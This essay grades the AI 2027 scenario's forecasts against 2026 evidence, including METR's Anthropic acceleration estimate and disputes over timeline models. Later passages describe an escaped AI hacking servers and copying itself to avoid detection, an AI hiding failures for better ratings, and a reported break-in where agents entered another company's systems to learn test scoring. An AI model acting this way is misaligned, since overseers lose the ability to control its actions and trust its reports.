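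The overall figure of 65 percent depends on how the graders combine the parts. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. AI Futures Project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, because the group is most uncertain about how capable an AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. This reason is sensible, and the choice gave a less flattering result than the other two methods.

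The choice matters when the graders turn the pace into a date. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that dividing both numbers by 0.65 moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. With the median of 84 percent, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75 percent.

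One of the lowest marks was for the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. AI Futures Project had overestimated how large this speed-up already was when the scenario was published. After a randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI, the team lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. In a reply below the grading, the team said the mark was arguably too harsh, because the speed-up had grown a good deal during the year. But the plot depends on the size of the speed-up, so a wrong starting point is a real error.

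Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. They were grading their own work, and some of the predictions were easy to get right. They say a long passage on how companies train AIs to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They also found that the race between companies was closer than in the story. A reader pointed out that each company was ahead in something different and asked which one they thought was in the lead. The objection is fair, because they can't measure the leader's advantage without identifying the leader.

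### The figures for 2026

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, and the team gives 1.9 for the end of the year. The best evidence on the actual speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

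METR's estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

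METR's figure and the scenario's multiplier measure different things. METR compares all progress, from better algorithms and from more computing power, with an earlier period. *AI 2027* compares algorithmic progress alone with what the same company would achieve without AI. A rough conversion is possible, because the scenario says that algorithms account for about half of AI progress. If AI multiplies that half by *m* and leaves the other half alone, then

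overall pace = ½ + ½*m*, so *m* = 2 × overall pace − 1.

For METR's main estimate, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which gives a multiplier of about 2.4. Other readings of the evidence give lower multipliers.

| Reading of the evidence | Overall pace due to AI | Multiplier on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times as fast, 80% due to AI | 1.72 | 2.4 |
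| 1.9 times as fast, 50% due to AI | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 1.4 times as fast, 80% due to AI | 1.32 | 1.6 |

In the first row, reality is ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. In the second it matches that figure, and in the third it is behind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same 1.7 and puts reality five months ahead of the story. The simple conversion suggests a lead closer to two months, because in the story's January 2027 the newest version of Agent-1 doubles algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it.

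The second row reflects an objection in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test would buy more computing power to test them, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50 percent. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

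A third measure, how much faster the researchers themselves are working, produces much larger numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would be if AI has doubled overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, so the researchers' work must have sped up by a factor of four to nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Kwa (2026) inferred a speed-up of more than two from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Depending on the measure, a newspaper could therefore accurately report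 that AI has made research 1.7, 2.4 or 10 times faster at the same company in the same month.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026. The team's grading post gives $55 billion for the same year, but that is an annualised rate, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The two figures are consistent, because a company that starts the year at a rate of $20 billion, as OpenAI did, and grows steadily to $55 billion earns about $35 billion over the year. Comparing a company's latest annualised revenue with the $35 billion would make the scenario look too cautious, so a fair comparison has to wait for full-year accounts.

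The story puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 12 percent. Whether that is accurate depends on whether the grader counts chips by location, owner or user, since a Chinese company can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre. The figure also includes smuggled chips, which are hard to count because their owners hide them. An estimate of 9 or 15 percent would therefore hardly refute the story's figure.

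The prediction of a 10,000-person protest gives a place, a size and a deadline, so readers can check it against newspaper archives once the year is over. It is also the figure that matters least, because nothing later in the plot depends on it. A march of 6,000 people would make the prediction false but show little about public opinion.

### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism of the scenario's date is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal. It mainly disputes the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon (the length of coding task an AI can complete) might take 10 percent less time than the last.

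In such a model, the starting point has little effect on the arrival date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and AI can replace human coders once it manages tasks that take a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs about 14 doublings to reach that level, which take 31 months. An AI that can do only one-minute tasks needs about 20 doublings, which take 35 months. Starting with tasks 60 times shorter therefore delays the result by only four months. If every doubling took four months, the delay would be two years.

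Measurements of existing AIs affect the date forecast by the AI 2027 timelines model much less than the model's apparent precision suggests. titotal argued that neither theory nor METR's data justified the acceleration it assumes, and found that a published graph didn't match the model. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland accepted and corrected several errors. He still defended acceleration as likely, and argued that people have to plan on some view of the dates, even one that relies heavily on judgement.

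The critique seems right about the model, and Lifland seems right that a forecast is needed. Even the people who built the forecast disagreed about how soon AIs would match the best human coders. FutureSearch (2025), the forecasting company that co-wrote it, had expected this to take about three times as long as the rest of the team did.

The faulty graph also made the scenario harder to grade, because the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. By February 2026, METR's measurements were growing at 66 percent of the pace in the graph but 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model that reaches the milestone in March 2027.

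### How the team's dates changed

In December 2025, the team replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference arose because the team expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In 2026, the team moved its forecasts earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
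|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027 |

The first and last rows use different milestones, so they don't show that he simply returned to where he began. The changes within each pair of rows are easier to interpret.

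*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives both measured and subjective reasons for the change in April. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A new Anthropic model also impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the task length AI must manage to automate coding from three years of a person's work to one. Reaching the lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less.

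By August the team had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses": nobody knew what time horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon's growth should accelerate. These are close to titotal's objections. The team added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and its dates became slightly earlier.

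METR's report then contradicted an assumption that had helped push back the team's dates in December. Five days after the report came out, the team announced its new forecast under the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All of its members now think that an AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

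Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 once they discard every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

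In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The futures that pass the filter were therefore rare in the model, which had just failed badly. If it failed because of a mistake in its design, those futures are a poor guide to 2027. The team looked for a mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

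Some observers were less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, in a document accompanying a new model, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What a right date would show

If an intelligence explosion did begin in 2027, the team would deserve credit for taking that year seriously in 2025, when most experts gave much later dates. Some of the plot would also become more believable, since a writer who expects AI to automate AI research quickly has good reason to describe hurried decisions.

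A correct date would reveal little about whether the rest of a scenario is right. An observation favours one scenario over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Two scenarios might both predict an intelligence explosion in September 2027, but in one the AI secretly works against its makers, and in the other it does what they want. If the explosion happens then, both scenarios are equally right about the date, and a reader who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the AI would secretly work against its makers should still think so.

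A grader testing the plot has to check what drives it, including OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, which gives its committee room to consider a pause. By early 2026 the real-world lead was two months at most. If it stays that small, the committee could vote in October 2027 as it does in the slowdown ending, and a rival could still build the dangerous AI. The scenario could therefore be wrong about who has the power to stop development even if it gets the year right.

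The original supplement based its date mainly on the time horizons of coding AIs, while the November update relies mostly on measured acceleration inside Anthropic. If 2027 turns out to be right, the team's sense of the overall direction will have been more accurate than either of its formal models.

### Whether events were stranger than the stories

Yudkowsky and Soares expect real events to be too messy for a believable story, and several events of 2026 seem to support this. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Less than a month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had published *A Severe Misalignment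 of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but protested that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because they saw understanding as the real aim.

The 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* contain nothing like either event. In them, AIs write code, help with AI research and take over some office work, and the public worries about jobs. A writer could have predicted in 2025 that AI would get good at mathematics, since proofs are easy to check and companies were already training models on them. It would have been much harder to predict that the world's best mathematicians would object to the solutions, arguing that solving the problems was not the point.

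The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a closer match. In January 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Real agents broke into another company's systems six months earlier. In the story, the concern is that Agent-2 might want to survive, whereas the real agents mostly seemed to want to know how their test was scored. Agent-1 has a similar motive in the story, where it sometimes hides its failures to get better ratings. *AI 2027* included most elements of the break-in, but it didn't combine them into hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a message board.

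Whether these count as hits depends on how broadly the grader describes them. Dozens of stories would match "AI makes discoveries and some experts object". If the grader required twenty-five Fields medallists to sign a declaration in September, no story would match, but stories would also miss ordinary events described in that much detail. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Congressional hearings are routine, but the choice of that subcommittee would seem like a joke in a novel.

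Picking the year's oddest news and searching the scenarios for it also guarantees a result, as counting only the hits does. A fairer test would draw events at random from a list made by someone who hadn't read the scenarios, and mix them with invented events described at the same length and level of detail. People who had missed the year's news would then rate how strange each event seemed. Nobody appears to have done this, so the claim that reality is stranger remains plausible but largely untested.

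The acceleration at Anthropic is the one case to which forecasters had assigned a probability beforehand. Their forecast, made three months earlier, put it below 4 percent. Yet the multiplier it implies, between 1.6 and 2.4, is close to the 1.9 that the same team had given for the end of 2026 in *AI 2027*, a scenario that was 19 months old and that the team had since decided was too fast.
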